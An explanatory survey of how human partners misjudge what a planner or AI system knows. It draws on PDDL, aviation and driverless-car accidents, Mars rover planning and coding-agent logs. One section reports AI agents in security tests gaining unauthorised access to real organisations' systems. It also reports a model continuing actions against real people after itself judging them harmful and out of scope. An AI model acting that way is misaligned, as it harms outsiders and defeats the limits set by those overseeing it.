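# Human-agent teams and the gap between what a planner knows and what its human partner thinks it knows

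## What a planner knows and what its human partner can see of it

In a human-agent team, people and artificial intelligence systems work towards a common goal. The artificial member may be a robot, a program that advises on decisions, or a software assistant that acts on someone's behalf. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this kind of teamwork with supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to machines and then monitors their performance. In a team, what each member does depends on what the other does over a whole series of actions, and therefore also on what the other knows.

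Many of these systems contain a planner, the part that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A planner works from a planning model, which holds the current state, the available actions with their conditions and effects, the costs, and the goal. "The planner knows that the door is open" is shorthand for "the planning model records the door as open".

Suppose a robot stands in the lobby of an office building after a fire. It must reach the stairwell at the far end, either by a short corridor on the east side or a long one on the west. The robot's human partner sits outside with a radio and has just heard from a firefighter that rubble blocks the east corridor. The robot has only the floor plan from before the fire.

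*Plan or not* (2014) describes an experiment with almost this set-up. A simulated humanoid robot had to report casualties in a sixteen-room building, and both the robot and a remote human partner started with the old floor plan. One minute into a twenty-minute run, the experimenters told the human which doors were blocked. The robot could discover a blocked door on its own only by trying to push it open and failing.

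### From the model to the plan

Researchers often write planning models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) defined in *PDDL* for a planning competition. An action in PDDL has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. For the robot in the lobby, the action "move" might have three preconditions: the robot is at one end of a corridor, the corridor joins that place to another, and the corridor is not blocked. The effect is that the robot is at the other end. The planner searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal is true at the end. With the old floor plan as its starting state, the planner finds a one-step plan to move through the east corridor, and this plan is correct according to the model.

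The world, the robot's planning model, and the human's beliefs about what that model contains are three separate things. Rubble may fill a corridor that the model shows as clear. A human partner who knows about the rubble can still wrongly believe that the model includes it.

A difference between the planner's model and the world is a knowledge gap if closing it would change the plan. The colour of the carpet doesn't count, because knowing it would leave the plan the same. Whether the human does anything about a gap depends on how the human's picture of the model differs from the model itself. Model reconciliation explains plans by stating these differences. Logicians have a formal notation for such nested beliefs, but a small table is enough for the corridor example.

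| | Human thinks the planner has the fact | Human thinks the planner lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner has the fact** | Human says nothing. Robot goes west. | Human reports the rubble. Robot was going west anyway, and the call wastes a few seconds. |
| **Planner lacks the fact** | Human says nothing. Robot drives to the rubble. | Human reports the rubble. Robot goes west. |

The harm occurs in the bottom left cell, where the planner lacks a fact that the human thinks it has, and even a careful human can end up there. Let *p* be the human's estimate of the probability that the planner lacks the fact, *c* the time a radio call takes, and *L* the time lost if the planner lacks the fact and nobody supplies it. Calling is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*. Suppose a call takes ten seconds and a wasted trip takes five minutes. The human should then call whenever *p* is above one in thirty. Someone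 who is 95% sure that the robot has the fact should still call, but someone who is 99% sure should not. If that 99% confidence is misplaced, the team loses five minutes, and trying harder would not have helped because the mistake is in the estimate *p*.

A human who wrongly thinks the planner knows a fact won't mention it, so no reply will correct the mistake. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because a human who thinks the planner lacks a fact will mention it, and the reply can correct them at once. Looking at the plan may not reveal that the planner lacks the fact. A human who sees "east corridor" on the screen may conclude that the robot's camera has found a way through, and approve the plan.

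Calls take the operator's time and attention, so telling the robot everything is a poor policy. The participants in *Plan or not* had to solve visual puzzles while they worked with the robot, because a real operator has other people to deal with and no time to manage every step.

### Kinds of gap

A model can lack a true fact, as with the rubble, or contain an outdated one. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives an air-defence example in which the team's new tactics are to ignore potential threats that are not heading towards friendly forces. The software agent still follows the older doctrine, which is to send an aircraft for a visual check whenever an intercept is possible. The human and the agent then give the same aircraft different orders, although each is following their own rules correctly.

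A wrong action condition misstates what the robot can do. In PDDL, an action with no stated preconditions is always executable. If the designer forgot to write that a door opens only when nothing leans against the other side, every plan that includes opening a door contains the same error.

Goals can be ambiguous too. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) use the example of the command "put a glass of water down" in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. A person would look for a table, but the words don't rule out putting the glass on the floor or letting go of it.

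The most awkward gap occurs when the planner's model has no variable for an object. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) mentions an agent that leans on a button without knowing the button exists. The agent's record of its own action cannot include pressing the button, because its model has no variable for the button.

A human partner can close some of these gaps much more easily than others. One sentence can tell the planner that the corridor is blocked, provided the model has a term for "blocked". In the search-and-rescue system described in *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010), a commander can give the planner new facts at any time, even after it has produced a plan, and an update can add a new object such as another zone. But "zone" is a type that the model already has. If a model had types only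 for zones and doors, a programmer would have to add a type for gas leaks before the commander could report one.

### Gaps that the planner represents and gaps that it does not

A recognised gap is one that the planner itself represents as uncertain. Fang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *MINT*, give a precise version. They write the knowledge gap as *u* and attach to it a set Φ_u of descriptors. Each descriptor φ fixes one complete version of the planning problem: how actions turn out and what rewards they bring. The true descriptor, φ*, lies somewhere in the set, and every yes-or-no answer from a human removes some of the alternatives. To decide whether a question is worthwhile, the system estimates how much the value of its best action varies across the set:

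σ²_u(s) = Var over φ in Φ_u of Q*_φ(s, a*)

Here *s* is the current state, *a** is the best action, and Q* is the total reward expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. If the variance exceeds a threshold and the system has detected a gap, such as an object it cannot identify with confidence, it starts working out what to ask.

In the lobby example, the east corridor is worth 10 if clear and 2 if blocked (again, invented numbers). A planner that considers both possibilities equally likely gets a mean of 6 and a variance of 16, so it asks if its threshold is below 16. The planner with the old floor plan has only "clear" in its set, so it gets a value of 10 and a variance of zero. A planner whose model correctly shows the corridor as clear also gets a variance of zero, so the two situations can't be distinguished by variance. Fang and colleagues assume that φ* is inside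 Φ_u, but it is outside when a gap is unrecognised.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, make the same point about AI agents in general. Uncertainty estimates cover only the variables that an agent represents, and outside those variables low uncertainty amounts to "confidence conditioned on an impoverished model of what matters". This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the corridor arithmetic supports its argument. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method for finding blind spots, which it defines as situations in which an agent errs because its training environment left out some feature of the real one. The method relies on feedback from an outside expert.

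Current systems have the problem too. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), on robots that plan jointly with people, says that existing approaches rarely maintain an explicit model of the knowledge gap. *ACCORD* (2026) classifies the failures of language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions. In 8 of 30 failures on a set of text-based household tasks, and in 11 of 30 on a set of tasks with everyday apps, the agent acted without getting information it needed. One agent, told to delete a payment card across several applications, deleted it in one and never checked the others. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that the problem is not limited to older planners.

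### Why the human cannot see the gap

An unrecognised gap leaves everything to the human partner, who is badly placed to notice it.

The gap arises partly because robots and people have different senses. In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) showed participants videos in which someone moved a ball from one container to another behind a curtain. The robot then had to point to the ball, and an eye-tracker recorded which arm the viewer glanced at beforehand. With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 viewers who gave a usable glance expected the robot to point to the old place, as a person would. With a transparent curtain, guesses were at chance. When the containers made telltale noises, the researchers took all eight usable glances to mean that viewers assumed the robot had heard the move. That would be an example of the harmful error, since viewers would be crediting the robot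 with a fact it may not have. This result deserves some caution, however, because the article is inconsistent about which arm signals that belief.

Practice helped more clearly than instruction. Over five trials with a robot whose vision differed from a person's, correct predictions rose from 26% to about 70%, with most of the gain after a single trial. Predictions were 63% correct with written information about the robot's senses and 44% correct without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Describing what the sensors can detect in a manual may therefore not help the human partner much.

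Updates can also reach the planner late or not at all. *Plan or not* points out that someone has to interpret many reports from a disaster scene by hand, and that some human knowledge does not fit into a planning model. In the system of Talamadupula and colleagues, software has to turn a commander's speech into a goal or a fact before a monitoring program can change the planner's problem and start a new search. A human who has said "the east corridor is blocked" may reasonably believe that the planner now has this fact, but it won't if the software transcribed "east" incorrectly.

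PDDL assumes that every statement not listed as true at the start is false, unless the designer declares otherwise. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) observes that robot planners often rely on this closed-world assumption although they operate in an open world. Careful design does not prevent the errors this can cause. The "move" action in the lobby does require that the corridor is not blocked, but the planner counts that condition as met because it finds no statement that the east corridor is blocked. A human who learns that the robot "checks for blocked corridors" will be wrongly reassured.

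PDDL has an open-world option, but according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners support only the language's most basic subset or a little more. Some designers use the closed-world notation instead. The service robot in *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* (2020) starts with certain facts written as negations to mark that it knows nothing about them, so an outsider reading "not in the kitchen" could easily think the robot knows this to be true. Another remedy is to sense everything before planning, but Talamadupula and colleagues reject this because a robot in an open world cannot tell when it has finished. They also reject planning for every contingency as impractical.

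Letting the human inspect the planner's model would help less than hoped, because its terms may not mean what they mean to a person. The names in a PDDL model have "no intrinsic meaning", according to the PDDL guide. The meaning of "clear", for example, depends on which actions change it and where the starting state lists it. A designer may have used it to mean "no closed door", while the human reads it as "nothing in the way". Wray and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an operator makes a rule about "fast-moving threats" but the agent has no definition of that category.

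The human usually sees the finished plan, which is a list of actions. Ghallab and colleagues define a solution as a series of actions that is feasible from the starting situation and makes the goal true. That definition does not require a list of the facts on which feasibility depends. "Move to the stairwell by the east corridor" reads the same whether a sensor has just confirmed that the corridor is clear or the planner has never received any information about it.

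### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues propose three requirements for machines to work as teammates. Observability means letting others see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment, and being able to read their signals. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when choosing their own. Directability means being able to direct others and to take direction from them. It includes both commands and warnings meant to change what someone does, so the radio call about the rubble is an example.

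A system can do well on one requirement and poorly on another. The planning robot in *Plan or not* displayed the actions open to it, highlighted the one it would take next, and gave the human ten seconds to choose a different one. This made the robot easy to direct and its next step predictable. But the article describes no display of which doors the planner treated as passable. A participant could have inferred this if a blocked door still appeared among the available actions, but would have had to do so within ten seconds while also solving a puzzle. The interface treated a lack of response as approval, and the robot went ahead.

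Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they ask for enough observability to support the work at hand. If a robot reported everything in its model, the one false line about the east corridor would be hard to spot among the many true ones.

Evidence about this gap comes from very different sources. Accident investigations and observations of working systems show it where the stakes are real, but they seldom show how often a team escaped harm by luck. Theorists study what partners must know about each other's knowledge for a joint plan to succeed, and what an explanation must contain to correct a false picture. In experiments with people, researchers can withhold a chosen fact and measure how much worse the team does, or change the display, the explanation or the chance to ask. These experiments usually involve simulated tasks and volunteers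 who have known the system for less than an hour. Simulations and robot trials test planners that ask for missing facts, often with answers more reliable than a busy person would give. The newest evidence comes from tests that give language-model agents deliberately incomplete instructions. Researchers can run many such tasks and check afterwards whether the agent asked, guessed or carried on.

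## Accidents and incidents in which people misjudged what a system knew

Accident investigators can sometimes recover both what a system had on record and what the people involved believed. Logs and memory chips preserve the system's records. Voice recordings and cameras give some idea of the people's beliefs, which are usually much harder to establish.

### The wrong beacon near Cali

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, flew into a mountain during its descent, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. According to Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, the aircraft had no fault and the weather played no part.

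The 757 had a flight management system, a computer that stores the positions of radio beacons and can steer the aircraft from one to the next. It is a very simple planner, in that the pilots name the points and it works out the course between them. The crew had set it up for a landing from the south. About five minutes before the crash, the controller offered them a straight-in landing from the north, and they accepted after a four-second exchange. The new approach led past the Tulua beacon to the Rozo beacon, just short of the runway. The approach chart marked Rozo with the letter R, and one of the pilots typed R into the computer.

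Colombia had assigned the letter R to two beacons, Rozo and one in Bogotá called Romeo. The database could not hold two entries under one code, so its supplier gave R to Romeo and filed Rozo under its full name, because Bogotá is the larger city. Typing R produced a list of twelve beacons, ordered from nearest to farthest, with Romeo at the top and Rozo missing. The pilot selected the top entry, which Aeronautica Civil calls "a logical assumption", and the aircraft turned left towards Bogotá, still descending.

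The database was accurate and held both beacons at the right positions. On the pilots' chart, R meant Rozo, and they thought it meant the same in the computer. Nobody had told them otherwise, although one company supplied both the chart and the database. A PDDL model can mislead in the same way when its designer and its reader understand "clear" differently. The list of twelve beacons was in effect a clarifying question, but it did not include Rozo.

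The crew had a chance to notice the error before the turn. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line appeared on the map display, pointing off the edge to the east-northeast, while Cali lay to the south. The line became solid only when someone pressed the button to execute the change. American's rules required pilots to check the coordinates and get the other pilot's agreement before pressing it. The crew skipped this plan review because they were in a hurry. A little over two and a half minutes before the recording ended, the first officer asked where they were. The pilots then turned back towards the runway, but by then they were well to the east, and the map display did not show the mountains in between.

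They had also misjudged the computer a few minutes earlier. The controller had cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua. The captain entered a course "direct to" Cali, and the software removed every intermediate point from the displayed route, including Tulua and Rozo, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, *Boeing 757-223*. The captain kept looking for Tulua after the aircraft had passed it, because the display did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them. Aeronautica Civil attributes his persistence to training, which had taught pilots that the system either worked or failed completely. A pilot who got odd results from a working display would therefore assume he had mistyped something. Boeing had already written a software change that kept intermediate points on the display, but this aircraft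 didn't have it.

Aeronautica Civil lists the mismatched names and the disappearing waypoints only as contributing factors. Its probable causes are the crew's poor preparation and use of automation, their failure to abandon the approach, their loss of awareness of where they were, and their failure to return to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. A crew with more time might have typed the same letter but caught the error.

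### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's record of the final seconds and published it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

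The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and used the class to predict the object's goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be expected to continue along it. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It could still have predicted a crossing from the woman's measured movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

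The software classified the woman as a vehicle, then as "other", and then switched between the two several times before settling on a bicycle. Shortly before impact it switched to "other" and back to bicycle. Each change of class discarded her earlier positions, so although she was walking steadily across the road, she repeatedly appeared as a new object, either standing still or moving with the traffic in the next lane. This was an unrecognised gap. A person might take such frequent changes of label as a sign of doubt, but nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that the software used them that way.

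The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator to the delay. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator could know very little of this from inside the car. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, and the NTSB mentions no display of how the software had classified the objects around it. Until it brakes, a car that has recognised a pedestrian looks the same as one that has not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would still probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, because she could have seen the woman herself. She could have braked without knowing what the software had detected.

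This operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause and rules out her knowledge of the system as a factor. The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that a planner can lack important knowledge, but weak evidence that its human partner misjudged what it knew. The NTSB does attribute her inattention to automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system that usually works, and she had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times. Her estimate *p* in the radio-call rule, that the system lacked something important, may have drifted too low. But a bored operator with an accurate estimate might have looked at her phone just as often.

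Earlier in the same trip, the software had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator had taken control three seconds later. If it had also sounded an alert when it first changed the woman's label, 5.2 seconds before impact, and the operator had responded as quickly, the car would still have been roughly 40 metres from her. It needed about 22 metres to stop at the braking rate that local police estimated for that stretch of road. But such an alert would probably also sound for many harmless objects. Uber said it had introduced the one-second delay because of concerns about false alarms.

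Uber's engineers were in a better position than the operator to notice the gap, because they had chosen the rules for pedestrians and emergency braking and had months rather than seconds to notice it. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision-warning and emergency-braking systems whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. That left the operator as the main safeguard against errors that her tablet did not display.

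### A simulation with a live internet connection

The human partner can also supply the false fact. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which the company's Claude models, working as agents, gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations. One outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

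The agent's description of its surroundings was false, and the testers who gave it that description evidently believed it. Unlike in the corridor example, nobody knew the missing fact. If the agent had asked whether it was offline, the testers would presumably have said yes. Comparing the agent's model with what the testers thought it contained would have shown no difference on this point.

Anthropic later searched about 141,000 of the agents' transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and found three of the incidents. This first search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August. A person could have found the fault at once by checking the network connection before the test.

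It is less clear how much the false description caused the intrusions. Anthropic ran two newer models through a simulated copy of one of the tests. The newer models took harmful actions less often than the original model, Claude Mythos 5, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. That fits the idea that the false belief led to the intrusions, but a model could also make that statement as an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. The statement was also true in the copy, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

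The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 acted against real people outside a test, though AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation, adding to the model's working summary up to sixteen statements indicating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all sixteen, however, it continued in every sample, so a missing fact was not the cause of its behaviour.

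### The limits of case reports

A single well-documented case, such as Cali, is enough to show that a code with two meanings can send an experienced crew the wrong way even when the data are correct and the equipment works. How much detail investigators can reconstruct depends on what the machines recorded. Uber's logs show the software's errors to a tenth of a second. Flight 965's recorder did not store what the pilots entered into the flight computer, so investigators had to work from a memory chip and simulator tests, and they could not establish which pilot selected Romeo.

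Case reports provide almost no evidence of how often a mechanism operates, because investigators mostly study the occasions on which it did harm. Nobody counted the crews who typed R, saw the dashed line and corrected the entry. Whether a mistake becomes a case can also depend on something unrelated to it. The pilots of flight 965 pulled up when the ground alarm sounded but left the speedbrakes, the wing panels that slow an aircraft, extended. According to one study's calculations, retracting them a second into the climb could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point of impact. It might then have cleared the ridge, and the same false belief about the letter R would have led to a near miss.

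A large number of trips or transcripts doesn't necessarily show how often people misjudge a system. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB doesn't say how many people crossed safely even though the software misclassified them. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found four in all, or one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000 because the wider search included many transcripts from other kinds of work. Neither rate measures how often agents act on false descriptions, since most such episodes may do no harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AISI incident came from a test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so its frequency would not apply to ordinary use either. Surveys of pilots and observations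 of remote assistance for driverless cars come closer to measuring how often people misjudge a working system.

Claims about remedies need similar care. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have handled the Tempe crash. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. In both cases, the engineers already knew the details of the accident. The results don't show how the same systems would handle the next unforeseen situation, or how often they would brake unnecessarily.

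American had used a similar crash near Kathmandu in 1992, in which the crew also kept trying to work out their position through the flight computer, to train more than 95% of its pilots. Aeronautica Civil thinks the pilots of flight 965 had probably taken this training. If so, it was not enough to prevent their crash, but it may have prevented others, which accident reports would not record.

Hindsight bias affects all of these judgements, because people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. The dashed line at Cali seems an obvious warning to anyone who knows about Romeo, but the pilots were also finding a new chart, losing height quickly and talking to the controller. The NTSB's table of the Tempe crash gives times in seconds before impact, but nobody in the car knew that an impact was coming.

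Witnesses are prone to the same bias. The controller at Cali had no radar and knew only what the crew told him. In his first interview, he reported no language difficulties. In a second, asked specifically about language, he said that one of the captain's requests had made no sense to him and that he would have told Spanish-speaking pilots so. He may well have been puzzled at the time, but he gave that answer knowing that the aircraft had crashed, so it is weak evidence of how clearly he saw the problem during the flight.

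## Observation of planning systems in daily use

In daily use, a misunderstanding between a person and a planner may waste a few minutes or have no effect. Researchers have looked for these minor misunderstandings by surveying users, watching them work and counting events in software logs.

### Pilots and the flight computer

Pilots found the Boeing 757's flight management system puzzling long before one turned flight 965 towards Bogotá and the aircraft crashed near Cali. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report that about 55% of the pilots in his study with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not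 understand.

Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, and also asked them to describe the surprises. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. Of the pilots who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them and 45% that there were modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had had these problems may have been more likely to reply, so both figures could be too high for the airline as a whole. But even if none of the other 752 had ever been surprised, the 90 or so who reported surprises would be about a tenth of the pilots who were sent the questionnaire.

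The pilots' descriptions show which parts of the logic they didn't know. The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, in which the computer plans and flies the climb or descent. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what it did to follow that path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. If the aircraft's speed drifted too far during a descent at a fixed rate, for instance, the software switched modes, and the rate of descent could change dramatically.

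In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did so but left the old cruise altitude in the flight computer. When the aircraft reached the point where its descent should have begun, it stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. By the time the pilots worked out why, they had passed that point, and when they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. Because the aircraft had been flying level at 29,000 feet, the crew could easily have assumed that the computer was using that altitude.

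Other pilots wrongly expected the computer to apply what they had entered everywhere. A pilot who entered a lower cruise speed could find the aircraft accelerating at the start of the descent, because the descent speed was on another page and the new entry did not change it. The gap can therefore remain even after the planner accepts an entry. In 54 reports, pilots had trouble getting the computer to accept an entry at all, mostly because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right format.

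Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 during fifteen simulator sessions. The crews picked up the standard tasks quickly, but in the last sessions they were still unsure how the parts of the system affected one another. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttles did during takeoff and climb but struggle to apply that knowledge to an aborted takeoff.

This qualifies the result of Thellman and Ziemke, whose viewers learned to predict a robot mostly after a single trial, but saw the robot's mistake every time. Pilots tend to settle on a few familiar methods, according to Sarter and Woods, and once they can work around the parts they don't understand, they have less reason to learn about them. A pilot may fly thousands of routine flights and learn very little about what the computer will do in an unusual one.

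### Planning a day on Mars

Pilots often have only seconds to work out what the computer is doing. The people who planned the work of NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed on Mars in January 2004, had hours, and they met every day to review the plan. They still had trouble understanding their planner, MAPGEN. Bresina, Jonsson and other MAPGEN developers describe the experience in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*.

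Staff on the ground had 19.5 hours to study the latest data from a rover and prepare its activities for the next day. Scientists requested more observations than the rover could make, to avoid wasting its time or energy. A scheduler then used MAPGEN to turn the requests into a plan that met the safety rules and resource limits, and presented it to scientists and mission specialists for approval.

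MAPGEN could build an entire plan at the press of a button. These plans contained nearly as many observations as possible, but the schedulers rarely used the feature. The plans had no structure that a person could easily follow, so a scheduler could not explain them at the approval meeting. They also ignored preferences that were missing from the planning model. A scientist could specify that three images of the atmosphere must be between thirty minutes and six hours apart, but not that wider spacing was better.

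The schedulers preferred to add a few requests at a time, or to choose a single activity and a rough time for it and let MAPGEN find the nearest slot that worked. This produced much the same kind of plan, but they understood it because they had seen it built up step by step. They could also apply preferences that the model lacked along the way. They had to do this on their own initiative, since MAPGEN did not prompt users for help while it was planning.

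MAPGEN enforced its constraints continuously, so when a scheduler moved one activity, others could move too. To limit this, the developers had the software choose the schedule that satisfied the constraints and was closest to the previous one.

Cases where MAPGEN blocked a change were harder to deal with. A scheduler could drag an activity only so far along the timeline, sometimes because of a real requirement and sometimes because of an arbitrary choice MAPGEN had made earlier. For example, the rover must not move its arm while driving, so MAPGEN had to put one of these activities first, even if either order would have been fine. Dragging the later activity towards the earlier one then pushed the earlier one ahead of it, and the two never changed places. The developers added a "super-move", which suspended such choices during the drag and replanned around the activity when the scheduler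 let go.

That helped with reordering but did not explain why an activity would not fit. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of constraints that could not all be satisfied. Schedulers found these lists useful when editing the scientists' constraints. During planning, however, a list could run to hundreds of items, many of them the planner's own ordering choices, and only the developers read them, to debug the software. When the planner rejected an activity, a scheduler would therefore have found it hard to tell whether the cause was a safety rule or an arbitrary choice that the planner could easily have reversed.

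Bresina and colleagues call the need for better explanations their clearest lesson. They were working on a way to compress the lists by merging steps that a scheduler already knew about. This typically cut examples from the mission to about a tenth of their length. A list of 300 constraints would still have about 30 items, which is a lot to read before a meeting. They worried that some merged items would be confusing, and proposed letting users expand them. The method was still research and not part of the mission's software.

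The developers give no figures for how often schedulers used each feature, and an outside observer might have noticed other problems. But the developers had little reason to exaggerate how seldom people used the most automated part of their own system. MAPGEN was still useful despite its poor explanations. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that staff were still planning with it more than two years into the mission.

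### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a tool that shows these workers a risk score. The tool predicts risk but leaves the choice of action to the worker, so it is a decision aid rather than a planner. The study is relevant here because a fault gave the tool wrong facts about some families while the workers had access to the right ones.

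For each child in a report, the tool calculates one score for the risk of another report and one for the risk that the child will have to leave home. The worker sees the highest scores among the children. During the study, 92.5% of reports had a score. If the score for leaving home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

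Because of the fault, the tool miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services. The workers could look up the correct history in the county's records and knew what the caller had told them. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they took the correct history into account and sent cases for investigation even when the score was low, relying on their experience and information from outside the tool.

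They could do this without suspecting a fault. A worker who had read the file and listened to the caller could disagree with the score while believing that the tool had read the same file. An independent view of the facts can protect people even when they are wrong about what the software knows, as it could have in Tempe.

Someone who reviews a plan often has less protection against factual errors than the hotline workers had. The workers had to make the decision themselves, so they had a reason to open the file. A person asked to approve a finished plan may have no reason to check the facts behind it and no second source for them. The supervisor rule made wrongly high scores harder to correct than wrongly low ones. A worker needed permission to override a score that was wrongly above the threshold, but could send a case with a wrongly low score for investigation without it.

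### Driverless cars that ask for help

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote staff to respond to its cars' requests for help. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) calls them "fleet response" agents. A car sends a request when it detects a gap in its information, so staff don't have to guess what it is missing. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that this arrangement can still fail.

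A power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed the answers. Some of the cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports from a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

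Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten questions a minute. If nine arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, so after half an hour sixty cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait six minutes. (These numbers are invented, as Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the number of staff or the waiting times.) In the rule for radio calls, the time *c* lost to a call was a fixed ten seconds. In San Francisco, the time lost depended on how many other cars were asking, and the power cut gave many of them the same reason to ask at once.

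Many of these questions probably depended on one fact, that the power was out across a large area. Anyone at the company following the news would have known this. Waymo now sends its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This replaces many answers about single junctions with one fact for the whole fleet. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

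Not everyone thinks the questions were the main problem. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Clearing them might have required moving particular cars first, which would be difficult if the remote staff dealt with each car separately. A correct answer about a junction would not help a car if another taxi was blocking its way.

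### How often coding agents ask

Coding agents are language-model programs that edit files and run commands for a programmer. They leave detailed logs, so researchers can count questions and interruptions on a scale that was impossible in studies of pilots or Mars schedulers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's own agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence that it recognises when it needs help, though Anthropic warns that it may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

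*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite balance in almost 18,000 sessions that software developers agreed to make public. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns (a turn is one user request and the agent's work on it), while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agent stopped. Their developers may not be typical users, and the sessions are mostly from later in 2026. The two teams may also have counted different things. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes requests for test results and passwords, which others might not call clarification.

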